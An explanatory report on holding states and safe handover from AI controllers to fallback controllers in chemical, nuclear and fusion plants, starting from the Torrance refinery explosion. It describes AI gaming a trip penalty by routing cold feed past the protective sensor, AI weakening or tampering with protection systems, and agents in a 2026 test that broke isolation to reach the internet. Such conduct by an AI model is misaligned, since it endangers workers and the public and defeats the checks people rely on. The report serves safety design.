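CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how two barriers failed to keep oil vapour away from the air and sparks. A layer of catalyst was supposed to collect on top of the closed valve below the reactor and seal it. Steam was supposed to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column, so that no vapour could flow back.

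Six years of flowing catalyst had worn a hole of about 100 square centimetres in the valve. The catalyst drained through the hole within minutes, leaving only the steam. The company's maintenance tests had shown that the valve could move, but not that it could seal.

After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to have workers open it. They reused a 2012 exception to the site's safety rules, which allowed the work as long as at least 0.9 tonnes of steam an hour flowed into the reactor, but nobody had calculated whether that was enough. The 2012 job had gone well, but that time the catalyst seal had held and the pressure in the column had been about half as high. In 2015, a leaking heat exchanger was letting lighter oil into the column and raising its pressure.

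On Wednesday morning, steam was escaping where workers needed to fit a metal plate. To protect them, operators cut the main steam flow from about 9 to 3.4 tonnes an hour, still well above the permitted minimum. The reactor's pressure fell below the column's, and oil vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator. A supervisor's personal gas alarm went off at 8:07. More alarms followed at about 8:40, and operators began evacuating the unit and raised the steam flow, but the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

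Four contractors needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. According to CSB (2017), the refinery ran at limited capacity for over a year, which cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion in higher fuel prices.

Safe Park had lasted almost 44 hours by then, and the lack of an immediate accident was poor evidence that it was safe. Staff relied on the valve's position and the steam flow, but neither showed whether the barriers worked. The CSB suggests measuring the catalyst level above the valve and the pressure difference between the reactor and the column. A low pressure difference should have triggered a full shutdown.

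The gas detectors on the exhaust had a similar weakness. They were designed to detect carbon monoxide, because engineers expected any escaping oil vapour to burn partially in the hot regenerator. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for that, so the vapour passed the detectors without setting them off.

Managers knew on Wednesday morning that the valve was leaking. Referring to the 2012 exception, one wrote in his meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" An operator asked whether the minimum steam flow should be much higher, and his supervisor told him the engineers had looked at it.

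The CSB gives four main reasons why the company stayed in Safe Park. Restarting from there was faster, and staff believed that a full shutdown could be more dangerous. Nobody analysed the risk of relying on steam alone, and no procedure required a shutdown when a barrier failed. The belief about shutdown was reasonable in general, as the Grand Gulf study shows, but nobody at Torrance compared the risk of shutting down with the risk of staying in Safe Park, given the unit's condition that morning.

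### What must engineers show before they rely on a holding state?

A holding state needs its own hazard analysis. Engineers first have to establish that conditions stay stable. For the example tank, this means temperature, pressure and composition stay steady with the feed off, and the mixture doesn't slowly decompose. They also have to calculate how hot the tank would get if the cooling failed during the hold.

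They also have to show that every barrier works in the holding state. A closed feed valve should have a recent leak test, and a flow meter or a rising level can show if liquid is still getting through. If a job such as opening a pipe removes or weakens a barrier, the original analysis no longer applies.

Monitoring has to detect the hazards of the hold, which may differ from those of normal running. Torrance's carbon monoxide detectors did not detect the hazard there, and a thermometer deep in an unstirred tank may also miss one. Staff need to agree beforehand on a limit for each measurement and what to do if it is crossed, so that nobody has to invent a rule under pressure to restart.

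The time limit comes from whatever runs out first, including people and supplies. Suppose the tank's main water supply fails during the hold and the backup lasts 60 minutes. If the reaction needs 40 minutes of cooling to finish, the operators can wait no more than 20 minutes before they begin the shutdown. In general:

longest safe wait = time the backup lasts − time the shutdown needs − margin

Finally, the plant needs to be able to shut down fully at any point during the hold. Staff should protect the pumps, valves and power that shutdown requires, and begin shutting down when a barrier fails or the time runs out. If the shutdown equipment is broken, as at McGuire, they have to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of shutting down without it.

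## How can an AI controller hand over safely?

Perez notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that halts them "in a safe state". In a plant, the process has to reach a safe state too, so something else has to take over while it can still handle the condition the process is in. How difficult that is depends on how much the AI controlled.

### Advice, setpoints and valves

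| What the AI does | What moves the valves | What happens when operators switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Advises operators | The basic control system | Nothing at first, and operators go on without the advice |
| Changes setpoints within bounds | The basic control system | Control continues, but at the AI's last setpoints |
| Moves valves or rods directly | The AI | Valves freeze or spring to their safe positions, unless another controller takes over |

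When an AI advises human operators, the operators are the weak point in a handover. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses and may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. A crew that has followed good AI advice for two years could struggle when it first has to work without it, unless the crew has practised.

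Most of the plant-level AI uses that CISA lists are advisory, such as spotting anomalies or predicting which pump needs maintenance. It notes that large language models typically work in business systems rather than on the plant floor.

An AI that changes setpoints leaves a conventional controller to operate the valves, and that controller keeps working after the AI stops. But the last setpoints may have been suitable for only a few minutes. Suppose the AI raises the feed rate of the example tank by 10 percent and is due to lower it 15 minutes later. If operators switch off the AI before then, the feed rate stays high. Designers therefore need to specify default setpoints and the order for returning to them, with the feed rate lowered before the temperature to avoid accumulation.

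In *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022) propose a related design in which a conventional controller calculates each valve position and the AI adjusts it by no more than a fixed limit. If the limit is 5 percentage points, switching off the AI moves the valve by at most 5 points. They argue that engineers can test such a design for safety because the AI's influence has a known maximum, but they report no plant test of it.

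Direct control is the hardest to hand over. If an AI moved a reactor's control rods and then stopped, the rods would stay where they were while the power drifted as xenon levels changed. A conventional controller therefore has to be ready to take over at once. Leaving it switched on is not enough, because most of these controllers add up past errors to correct for steady deviations, and this sum can grow without having any effect while the AI is in charge. At the handover, the controller would then throw a valve wide open or shut. Engineers prevent this by making the standby controller follow the actual valve position until it takes over.

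### The fallback chain

A plant with an AI controller can have four steps, from normal running to a full stop.

| Step | What happens at the tank | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller | The tank runs near its most profitable conditions | The AI stops responding, or the process nears the edge of what the next controller can handle |
| Conventional controller | The tank keeps producing at cautious setpoints | The controller can't keep the tank within limits, or people need time to find a fault |
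| Holding state | The feed stops, while cooling and stirring continue | Time runs out or a barrier fails |
| Protective shutdown | The protection system trips the tank | People finish the shutdown and check the plant |

The third step might be a safe-park point or a simple hot hold.

The plant should be able to skip steps. If each handover takes three minutes and the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, it rises by 18°C over three handovers in a row. When the cooling pump has failed, replacing the AI with a conventional controller doesn't help, because neither can cool the tank. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the process responds, so software fallbacks in general may no longer suit it. The trip has to stay available throughout, as it does with the milder fallbacks.

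### A simple controller behind a complex one

The usual design for the first handover comes from earlier efforts to let factories install new control software without risking a stoppage. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) address this problem in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They recount how a line manager refused a process improvement that had worked on a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down.

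The Simplex architecture puts the new software in control and keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over. Both controllers must meet the same safety requirements, but they don't have to produce the same outputs, so the new one can be faster or more efficient.

This is also why Simplex doesn't use an ordinary majority vote. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the two old ones outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the old one. In the three-computer version of Simplex, one computer controls the plant, which the other two monitor. If most of the monitoring computers detect a breach of the requirements, they remove the first from control within two sampling periods, or two seconds at one sample a second. That time is counted from when the breach becomes detectable, so a slow error that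 looks normal can last much longer.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They let audience members put bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the bugs could not make the control worse than before. A pendulum is a real physical system, but it holds no unreacted material and needs no cooling after it stops.

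Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs of this kind. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe three main parts: a monitor that watches the process and the main controller's commands, a backup controller, and a switch between the two controllers. The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain an AI without verifying the monitor and backup again, as long as the process and its equipment stay the same.

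The best evidence from real use comes from aircraft. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. A collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a human rather than an AI, but the structure is the same. The fallback's task was easier than it would be in a chemical plant, because a single manoeuvre lasting seconds was enough and the pilot could then fly on.

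*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same structure for controllers built on large general-purpose AI models. The AI would keep control only while a monitor found its continued operation justified. The fallback would need far fewer abilities than the AI because it would only have to maintain or restore safety.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees a system's safety only if the fallback controller and the switching logic run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share one computer, a single crash can disable them together.

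### When does the switch have to happen?

The monitor has to keep the process inside the recoverable set, the conditions from which the fallback can still reach a safe state. Waiting until the process is in danger is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save.

Take a second tank with a milder reaction, which normally runs at 110°C and trips at 135°C. Suppose that its fallback controller can turn the temperature around before the trip limit if it takes over at 130°C or below. The AI can heat the tank by at most 2°C a minute, and detecting a problem and switching controllers takes 3 minutes. As with a trip limit, the delay has to be subtracted. The temperature can rise by 6°C in that time, so the switch must begin by 124°C:

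switching temperature = highest recoverable temperature − fastest heating × (detection time + switching time)

If the thermometer may read 2°C low, the limit falls to 122°C. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a general form of this technique, in which engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the process can change and how often the monitor checks it.

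| Fastest heating | Detection and switching | Latest switching temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C a minute | 3 minutes | 124°C |
| 2°C a minute | 1 minute | 128°C |
| 1°C a minute | 3 minutes | 127°C |
| 4°C a minute | 3 minutes | 118°C |

The heating rate has to be the fastest that the heater, feed and water valves can physically produce together, rather than the fastest the AI has produced so far. Limiting how quickly the heater can respond lowers this rate, which gives the AI a wider temperature range.

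Temperature alone doesn't define the recoverable set. Suppose that complete reaction without cooling would warm the tank by 100°C, and that the fallback removes half of the remaining heat before the temperature peaks. With X for the unreacted share of the batch, the fallback succeeds if:

temperature at takeover + 50 × X ≤ 135

With 10 percent of the material unreacted, this gives the 130°C limit above. With 30 percent unreacted, the fallback has to take over at 120°C or below, and the switch has to begin by 114°C. If the AI had cooled the tank to 100°C and kept feeding until 80 percent was unreacted, the sum would be 140, and the tank would already be outside the recoverable set even though its thermometer read 10°C below normal. The factor of one half is a crude assumption, because the jacket removes a smaller share of the heat when the reaction runs faster. But the example shows that the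 monitor also has to track unreacted material, which it can estimate from the feed added and the heat removed.

It is difficult to work out the whole set in advance for a process with many variables. A computer can instead simulate the fallback while the plant runs. Before each command from the AI reaches the valves, the computer calculates how the command would change the conditions in the tank, and then what would happen if the fallback took over from there. If the simulated temperature stays below 135°C and the tank ends up in a condition that engineers have already shown to be safe, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

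In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that such checks can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. The paper's case studies were groups of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft. Neural networks controlled the aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands. For a tank, the method depends on a good model of the reaction. Prediction errors usually grow with the length of the simulation, and a tank may take an hour to settle, while an aircraft takes seconds.

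### Switching back

If the fallback takes over at 124°C, cools the tank to 123°C and automatically returns control to the AI, the AI may heat the tank to 124°C again, and control can switch back and forth repeatedly. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out valves. A latched switch avoids it by leaving the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. For the tank, the condition could be that the temperature has stayed below 115°C for half an hour and an operator has confirmed that the cause of the overheating is known.

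The alternative is to correct the AI's command instead of replacing it. A filter calculates the smallest change that keeps the process inside its safe set, so a command to open the heater fully might become a command to open it by a third. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such filters partly because they avoid chatter, although the filters need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) instead lists chatter as a drawback of filters, so an engineer would have to test for it on the actual valves with either design. A filter also leaves a faulty AI in charge, which is a poor choice if nobody knows what is wrong with it.

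If the fallback can recover from only a narrow range of conditions, the AI has little room to improve the plant's operation. For example, if engineers can prove recovery only up to 118°C, the AI has to give up control at 112°C, just above normal operation. Jäger and colleagues try to widen the range by preparing several fallback controllers and choosing between them according to the conditions. Their results come from mobile robots that follow a path, not from a process plant.

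Switching too readily can also lead people to disable the fallback. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, and this ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance. Plant operators who see the fallback take over unnecessarily every day may bypass it, as they do with sensors that trip falsely.

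### Why can the same protection system mean more accidents?

A company might install an AI controller, leave the protection system alone and conclude that the plant is as safe as before. That conclusion is wrong if the AI makes dangerous deviations more frequent:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the process really needs the protection system. Suppose there was one every ten years under the old controller, and the probability of failure on demand is 0.01. The plant would have 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in a thousand years. If the AI raises the demand rate to one a year, the result is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one in a hundred years. The risk has risen tenfold without any change to the protection system. (The multiplication slightly overstates the second figure. If the 0.01 comes from hidden faults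 and technicians test once a year, an exact calculation gives about 0.0074.)

To return to the old accident rate, the company could improve the protection system until it fails only one time in a thousand, or it could rely on the fallback controller to prevent nine of every ten demands on that system. The second option works only if the fallback doesn't fail together with the AI. A fallback that shares the AI's computer and thermometer would, like any hot backup controller, receive no risk-reduction credit under IEC 61511.

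The AI can also make each demand harder to meet. The 97°C trip limit of the first example tank was calculated for a temperature rise of at most 4°C a minute. If the AI can heat the tank by 6°C a minute by opening the heater valve and closing the cooling-water valve together, the limit has to fall to 120 − 6 × 5 − 3 = 87°C. The tank reaches 90°C in normal operation, so no trip limit is workable unless designers restrict how the AI can move the two valves.

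A company can check its assumed demand rate fairly quickly by counting demands. If the true rate is still one in ten years, the chance of two or more demands in three years is about 4 percent. If it has risen to one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is about 5 percent. Accident records would probably not reveal the increase, because even at the higher rate the plant has a 97 percent chance of going three years without an accident.

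An AI controller could also lower the demand rate by keeping the temperature steadier. Only trials on real plants can show whether AI control raises or lowers the rate.

### How do learned controllers fail?

A conventional controller follows a formula that an engineer can inspect, whereas a learned controller depends on its training data. Those data are scarcest for extreme conditions, where safety matters most. Schöning and colleagues note that such data are hard to collect because a well-run plant rarely enters those conditions. CISA adds that models become less accurate when production changes in ways that the training data don't cover. A new catalyst or supplier could be enough to reduce a model's accuracy.

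The simplest approach is to let the AI control the plant only within the ranges of temperature, feed and equipment condition in its training data. This catches a temperature above the range, but misses a temperature and feed rate that are each within range but never occurred together in the data. A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to recognise trouble.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal did this for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images (*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, 2024). They searched for images that would eventually lead the aircraft off the runway, at three times of day and under two kinds of cloud cover. They trained a detector on those images and had it trigger a fallback controller. This detector worked better than ones based on the size of the AI's errors or on its uncertainty,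 partly because many errors are harmless. Likewise, a 5°C error in the tank's estimated temperature matters far more at 120°C than at 80°C.

The detector has the same weakness as the controller, since it learned from a limited set of simulated conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the controller on its known failures, but caution that this may introduce new ones.

Wrong outputs can also look reasonable. A watchdog detects an AI crash, and a range check rejects a command to open a valve to 300 percent, but neither catches a command to set the heater to 40 percent when the right value is 25. The monitor therefore has to predict how conditions in the tank will change, instead of checking whether the command looks normal. Fixed bounds on each valve also help, but several permitted changes can be dangerous together. For example, slightly less heat and slightly more feed may both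 be within bounds, yet over an hour they fill the tank with unreacted material. The monitor also won't detect an error that ruins the product but stays within safe limits.

A shared sensor can defeat all these checks. If the AI, the monitor and the fallback all use the same thermometer, and residue makes it read 8°C low, the monitor will switch when the reading is 124°C but the tank is at 132°C. The fallback then takes over in a condition it can't recover from. The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type, and the protection system separate sensors as well. Software can check for missing or frozen signals and for readings outside a reasonable range, but these tests don't detect a slowly growing layer of residue, which can also coat the separate thermometer.

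Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor loses a sensor. The F-16 system doesn't act if equipment it depends on has failed, because a wrong recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground and the pilot is normally still in control. In a plant run by an AI, a monitor that stops acting leaves the AI unchecked. Losing the sensor should usually hand control to the fallback, or trip the plant if the fallback needs the same sensor.

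### Rewards that penalise trips

Some AI controllers learn by trial and error, usually in a simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. An obvious reward for a plant is the value of its output minus a penalty for each trip. The penalty discourages trips, but it doesn't apply when the plant runs just below the trip limit, where output is often highest.

Suppose that each degree closer to the limit earns another $2,000 a day and doubles the daily chance of a trip, and that the controller's reward subtracts $1 million for each trip. The expected reward is then highest at the temperature where the daily chance of a trip is about 0.29 percent. Running one degree closer would earn $2,000 more a day but add about $2,900 in expected penalties, while running one degree further away would save about $1,400 in penalties but give up $2,000 in earnings. At the most rewarding temperature, the plant trips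 about once a year, the same demand rate that raised the risk tenfold in the earlier example.

The penalty is too small because it leaves out accidents. If the protection system fails in 1 percent of demands and an accident costs 500 million dollars, each demand carries an expected loss of 5 million on top of the cost of the trip. With a penalty of 6 million, the best temperature is 2.6°C lower, and the plant trips about once in six years. These numbers are invented, but the underlying problem gets worse with a better controller, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the closer to the limit it can run for the same penalty.

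The reward also penalises trips instead of dangerous conditions, so keeping the protective thermometer's reading below its limit is rewarded as much as keeping the tank cool. If the AI can direct cold feed past that thermometer, training may favour doing so. Training may also favour trying to control a growing runaway reaction over accepting a shutdown, because a shutdown guarantees the trip penalty and a rescue might avoid it.

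Designers can penalize the AI for time spent near the limit and for unreacted material in the tank, and place the protective sensors where no single valve can cool just the sensors. They can also enforce the switching temperature outside the AI, so that no reward can change it. But a penalty that starts at 120°C gives the AI an incentive to run at 119°C, and an AI that trains with the fallback active may learn to run up to the switching temperature and rely on the fallback to take over. Counting how often the fallback takes over would reveal this, as long as the count isn't part of the reward.

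### Keeping the AI out of the protection system

Every calculation above assumes that the AI can't change the protection system. If the AI can raise a trip limit, bypass a sensor or reset a trip, one fault can cause a dangerous deviation and disable the protection against it. Multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability is then no longer valid, because the protection is most likely to fail when the AI has created the demand.

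Outsiders could exploit the same connection. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI's data, models or software to get around functional safety measures. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and apparently shut the plant down by mistake.

Software permissions alone are a weak barrier against a capable AI agent. Perez reports that in a July 2026 test of cyber skills with reduced safeguards, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. The setting was very different from a chemical plant, but the incident is a good reason to prefer physical separation. The protection system can send its readings out through a device that carries data only one way, and a key switch on the logic solver can block any reprogramming. Designers may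 still let the AI request a trip through a separate input that can't cancel or delay one, though this adds a new source of spurious trips.

An AI that is physically separated from the protection system can still weaken it by influencing people. An AI adviser might recommend bypassing a thermometer that it wrongly considers faulty, and an operator might agree. An AI that plans maintenance could extend the interval between a valve's tests from one year to two, which would double the valve's probability of failure on demand. Trip limits, bypasses and test dates therefore need approval from people who can check the reasons against evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

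## What have trials of AI control shown so far?

AI controllers have run parts of at least two working plants, helped adjust the power of a small research reactor, and controlled many simulated ones. Operating plants give the best evidence because they have worn valves, dirty sensors and products to deliver. A test facility has real hardware, but its staff choose the conditions and usually keep the hazard small. A simulation contains only the faults programmed into it. Nearly all of these trials measured how well an AI holds a process steady or follows a target, and very few tested what happens when something else has to take over.

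### A distillation column in Japan

The best-known plant trial took place at a Japanese chemical plant owned by JSR, a materials company. According to Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that built the system, an AI controlled a distillation column there for 35 days in a row, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

The column separates two liquids with similar boiling points by heating them so that more of one turns to vapour than of the other. The AI set the valves, and had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. According to the companies, conventional automatic control couldn't handle the job, so experienced operators had been setting the valves themselves.

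Engineers trained the AI in a simulator built from the plant's design data, using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good results. They then compared its decisions with live data and past operating records, including records of problems, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves, through the plant's existing control system, only after these checks. The project took 18 months.

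The companies kept the existing interlocks and planned how they would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa reports that people basically only had to monitor the column, and does not mention anyone using the plan. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the AI could control the column, but almost no evidence about how well the plant could run without it.

No automatic controller had managed this task before, so the obvious fallback was the operators. They were a good fallback in early 2022 because they had been setting the same valves by hand only weeks earlier. After several years of AI control, some of them will have retired and the rest will be out of practice.

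The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 the AI had controlled the column for almost a year. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, then formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same AI model still worked after the plant was modified during the shutdown. This is more informative than another month of steady operation, because the plant had changed since the AI was trained. But Yokogawa doesn't describe the modifications or claim that the AI controlled the column during the shutdown or the restart, when control is hardest.

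### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

In October 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant, where several AI agents jointly control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Such units usually wash the gas with an amine solution, then heat the solution with steam so it can be reused. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* (Gas Processing News, 2025), a trade-press version of the companies' announcement, describes a three-phase rollout that again followed training in a simulator. Its results are preliminary because the detailed evaluation was still under way.

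| | JSR column, now ENEOS Materials | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI controls | Valves for liquid level and heating | The core process of acid gas removal |
| Reported duration | 35 days, extended to almost a year | None given |
| Baseline | Operators setting the valves by hand | None specified |
| Reported benefit | 40% less steam, and no product outside specification | 10–15% less amine and steam, and about 5% less power |
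| What can override the AI | Interlocks, emergency shutdown equipment and operators | The existing plant's safety functions |
| Reported handovers to a fallback | None | None |

The 40 percent saving at the column applies to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a tenth of the site's steam, the whole site saved 4 percent. Manual control is also a lenient baseline. The owner can use it to judge whether switching to AI was worthwhile, but a newly designed conventional controller might have achieved part of the same saving. Yokogawa argues that conventional methods couldn't do the task, but it reports no side-by-side test.

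All these figures come from companies that sell or use the system. The professor who praises it in both announcements about the column works at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa. The algorithm has won awards, including a 2025 Vaaler Award that Yokogawa reports, but an innovation award does not replace a safety assessment. An independent assessor would need the plant's records of alarms, manual interventions and trips from before and after the change.

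Such records may soon exist for many more plants. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release from November, announces a version of the company's main control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. This could make AI control much easier to install, but it could also put the AI and its conventional fallback on the same system, where one fault can disable both.

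### A control rod in Indiana

The closest thing to a plant trial in nuclear power took place at PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power by moving an auxiliary control rod remotely, so nobody at the reactor had to move it by hand. The control system linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. The team started with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in simulation software.

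The aim was to hold the power steady and reduce small fluctuations. The reactor's own safety systems had priority throughout, and the laboratory reports no case in which they had to intervene. It does not report the length of the test, any measured improvement over the ordinary control loop, or the extent to which the learned model itself moved the rod. The test shows that remote automatic control of a real reactor is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of what the learning added.

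PUR-1 also avoids the main difficulty of stopping a power reactor, which is removing decay heat, because it produces only about 10 kW of heat. By the decay-heat formula, one hour after shutdown it would produce only about 100 watts, even if it had run continuously at 10 kW for a year, compared with 30 MW for a 3,000 MW reactor.

A controller spread over three states needs a plan for losing its connection. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a related programme at the same laboratory. Its tests on PUR-1 would include cutting or delaying communications, feeding false readings to a sensor, and introducing an unexpected change in reactivity, after which the system would have to bring the reactor back to normal. These tests are much harder than holding the power steady, but as of March 2026 they were only proposals. The reactivity test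 would also measure how well the controller itself recovers. To test the fallback, the team would have to switch the controller off halfway through the change.

Chatzidakis (2026), associate director of PUR-1, describes a controller with more built-in safeguards. One program identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or shutting down. Fixed rules then limit which actions the controller may consider, and a learned model predicts the result of each. The controller discards any action that is predicted to exceed a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. This check depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. The controller also needs a default for when it has discarded every action, and a scram is the obvious choice.

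Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such systems detect cyberattacks. The same shortage affects how well they detect rare faults.

### Simulated reactors

Most other work on AI control of fission reactors uses simulations. Much of it concerns microreactors, very small reactors that could power remote sites and would be expensive to staff around the clock.

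| Work | What the AI controls | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan's *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) | Power output as electricity demand changes | Simulated microreactor |
| *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) | Power output, and when to maintain the pumps | Simplified model of a salt-cooled reactor |
| University of New Mexico's *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026) | A microreactor designed for 1 to 10 MW of heat | Digital twin, a detailed software copy |

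*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces neural-network control of reactors back to at least the 1990s. It notes that several recent studies found that reinforcement learning followed changes in power better than a conventional controller with fixed settings. That baseline is easy to beat, because a reactor responds differently at different power levels and no single group of settings suits them all. A conventional controller that adjusts its settings to the power level would be a fairer comparison.

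The Michigan researchers chose to simulate a reactor following demand partly because this is simpler to model than a start-up. This is a sensible start, but it means these simulations mostly cover the phase in which a reactor is easiest to control.

The ACORN work does include faults. Agarwal describes a simulated test unit with 54 heater rods and 37 heat pipes (sealed tubes that carry heat away from the core) in a block of stainless steel. The controller predicts how the unit will respond and adapts when a heat pipe fails. This keeps the unit running despite a known type of fault, which is useful but different from handing over to a fallback when the controller itself is wrong.

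Agarwal's team also surveyed reactor developers, equipment vendors and universities, and received 47 responses. Only 21 percent considered AI necessary for autonomous operation. That is about ten people if everyone answered the question, so the exact share means little. Still, a reactor that needs few staff doesn't necessarily need an AI, and conventional automation is easier to analyse.

### GURU, a proposal in which physics decides

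The Californian company MSBAI built GURU, a set of cooperating AI agents for engineering and operations. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose extending the system to microreactors. In their design, learned models suggest actions, fixed rules check each important action against hard limits, and a validated physics model makes the final decision. They present the design as a version of Simplex, in which a trusted controller backs up a complex one, applied across many agents instead of a single control loop.

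MSBAI has built and measured much of this for other purposes. In one test, GURU set up airflow simulations for 100 aircraft shapes it had not seen before, and the share that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. The company has also used GURU to predict collisions in orbit and to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft, and has applied its training method to detecting anomalies in reactors. Several of the mechanisms are still research goals for reactor control.

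Grosvenor and colleagues derive five requirements for safety-critical AI from official documents and research in nuclear power, aviation and space. The table applies them to the example tank.

| Requirement | What it could mean at the tank |
|---|---|
| A validated reference decides | A heat-balance model, tested against the real tank, has to confirm each feed or heating command |
| An independent check on every important action | Separate rules block any command that would exceed a limit |
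| A response to unfamiliar conditions and uncertainty | The AI loses control if the feed is unlike anything in its training data |
| A human can override | An operator can take control at any time |
| A documented lifecycle | The company keeps records of training, tests and changes |

According to the paper's abstract, guidance in nuclear power, aviation and national security now requires this pattern. In the main text, the sources are described more cautiously, as a mixture of assessments, proposals, policy papers, research and an unfinished standard that don't amount to a single certification regime. Meeting the five requirements therefore wouldn't be enough to get a reactor controller approved.

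In the aircraft test, a quarter of the airflow simulations didn't reach a stable solution. An engineer can run those again, but when a physics model has to approve a valve movement within seconds, there may not be time for a second attempt. The plant therefore needs a rule for what to do when the model gives no answer. The model can also be wrong about the plant, for example if a delivery of feed is more concentrated than it assumes.

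### Stopping a fusion plasma

Fusion researchers use AI to design the shutdown itself. A tokamak, the most common type of experimental fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of extremely hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. A large electric current through the plasma helps keep it in place.

Much of the learning research in this field is about holding the plasma steady. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), for example, is about keeping the plasma at the right height, since a tall plasma tends to drift up or down until it hits the wall. Ending an experiment is a separate problem. Operators have to lower the current, heating and plasma size together, and a bad combination can make the plasma unstable.

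If that happens, the plasma may collapse within milliseconds, an event called a disruption. The energy stored in the magnetic field of the current is:

energy = ½ × inductance × current²

A current of 1 million amperes in an inductance of 2 microhenries stores 1 megajoule of magnetic energy. Releasing that energy over half a second produces an average power of 2 MW, but releasing it in a five-millisecond disruption produces 200 MW. The heat can damage the wall, and the sudden change in current puts large forces on the structure.

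At TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, a team from MIT and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a model on a few hundred earlier experiments. They then used reinforcement learning to design ramp-downs that avoid known limits, and tried them on the machine with encouraging results. This evidence comes from a test facility, and the AI planned the ramp-down beforehand, so people could inspect the plan before using it and switching the AI off during the experiment would have changed nothing. But a ramp-down planned for one set of conditions may not suit a plasma that is already in trouble, so operators would need several plans and a quick way to choose between them.

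A good ramp-down at the TCV tokamak is little evidence that an AI could manage a fission shutdown, because the two are hard for different reasons. In a tokamak, the fusion reactions die out as soon as the plasma cools, and most of the danger to the machine comes from cooling the plasma too fast. A fission reactor's chain reaction also stops quickly, but the hard part is removing the decay heat. A future fusion power plant would have some decay heat too, from walls that had become radioactive, but much less than a fission reactor of the same power.

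### What can an uneventful trial prove?

Suppose a handover from the AI to its fallback fails with probability p, and each handover is independent of the others. The chance that n handovers in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with n successes, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

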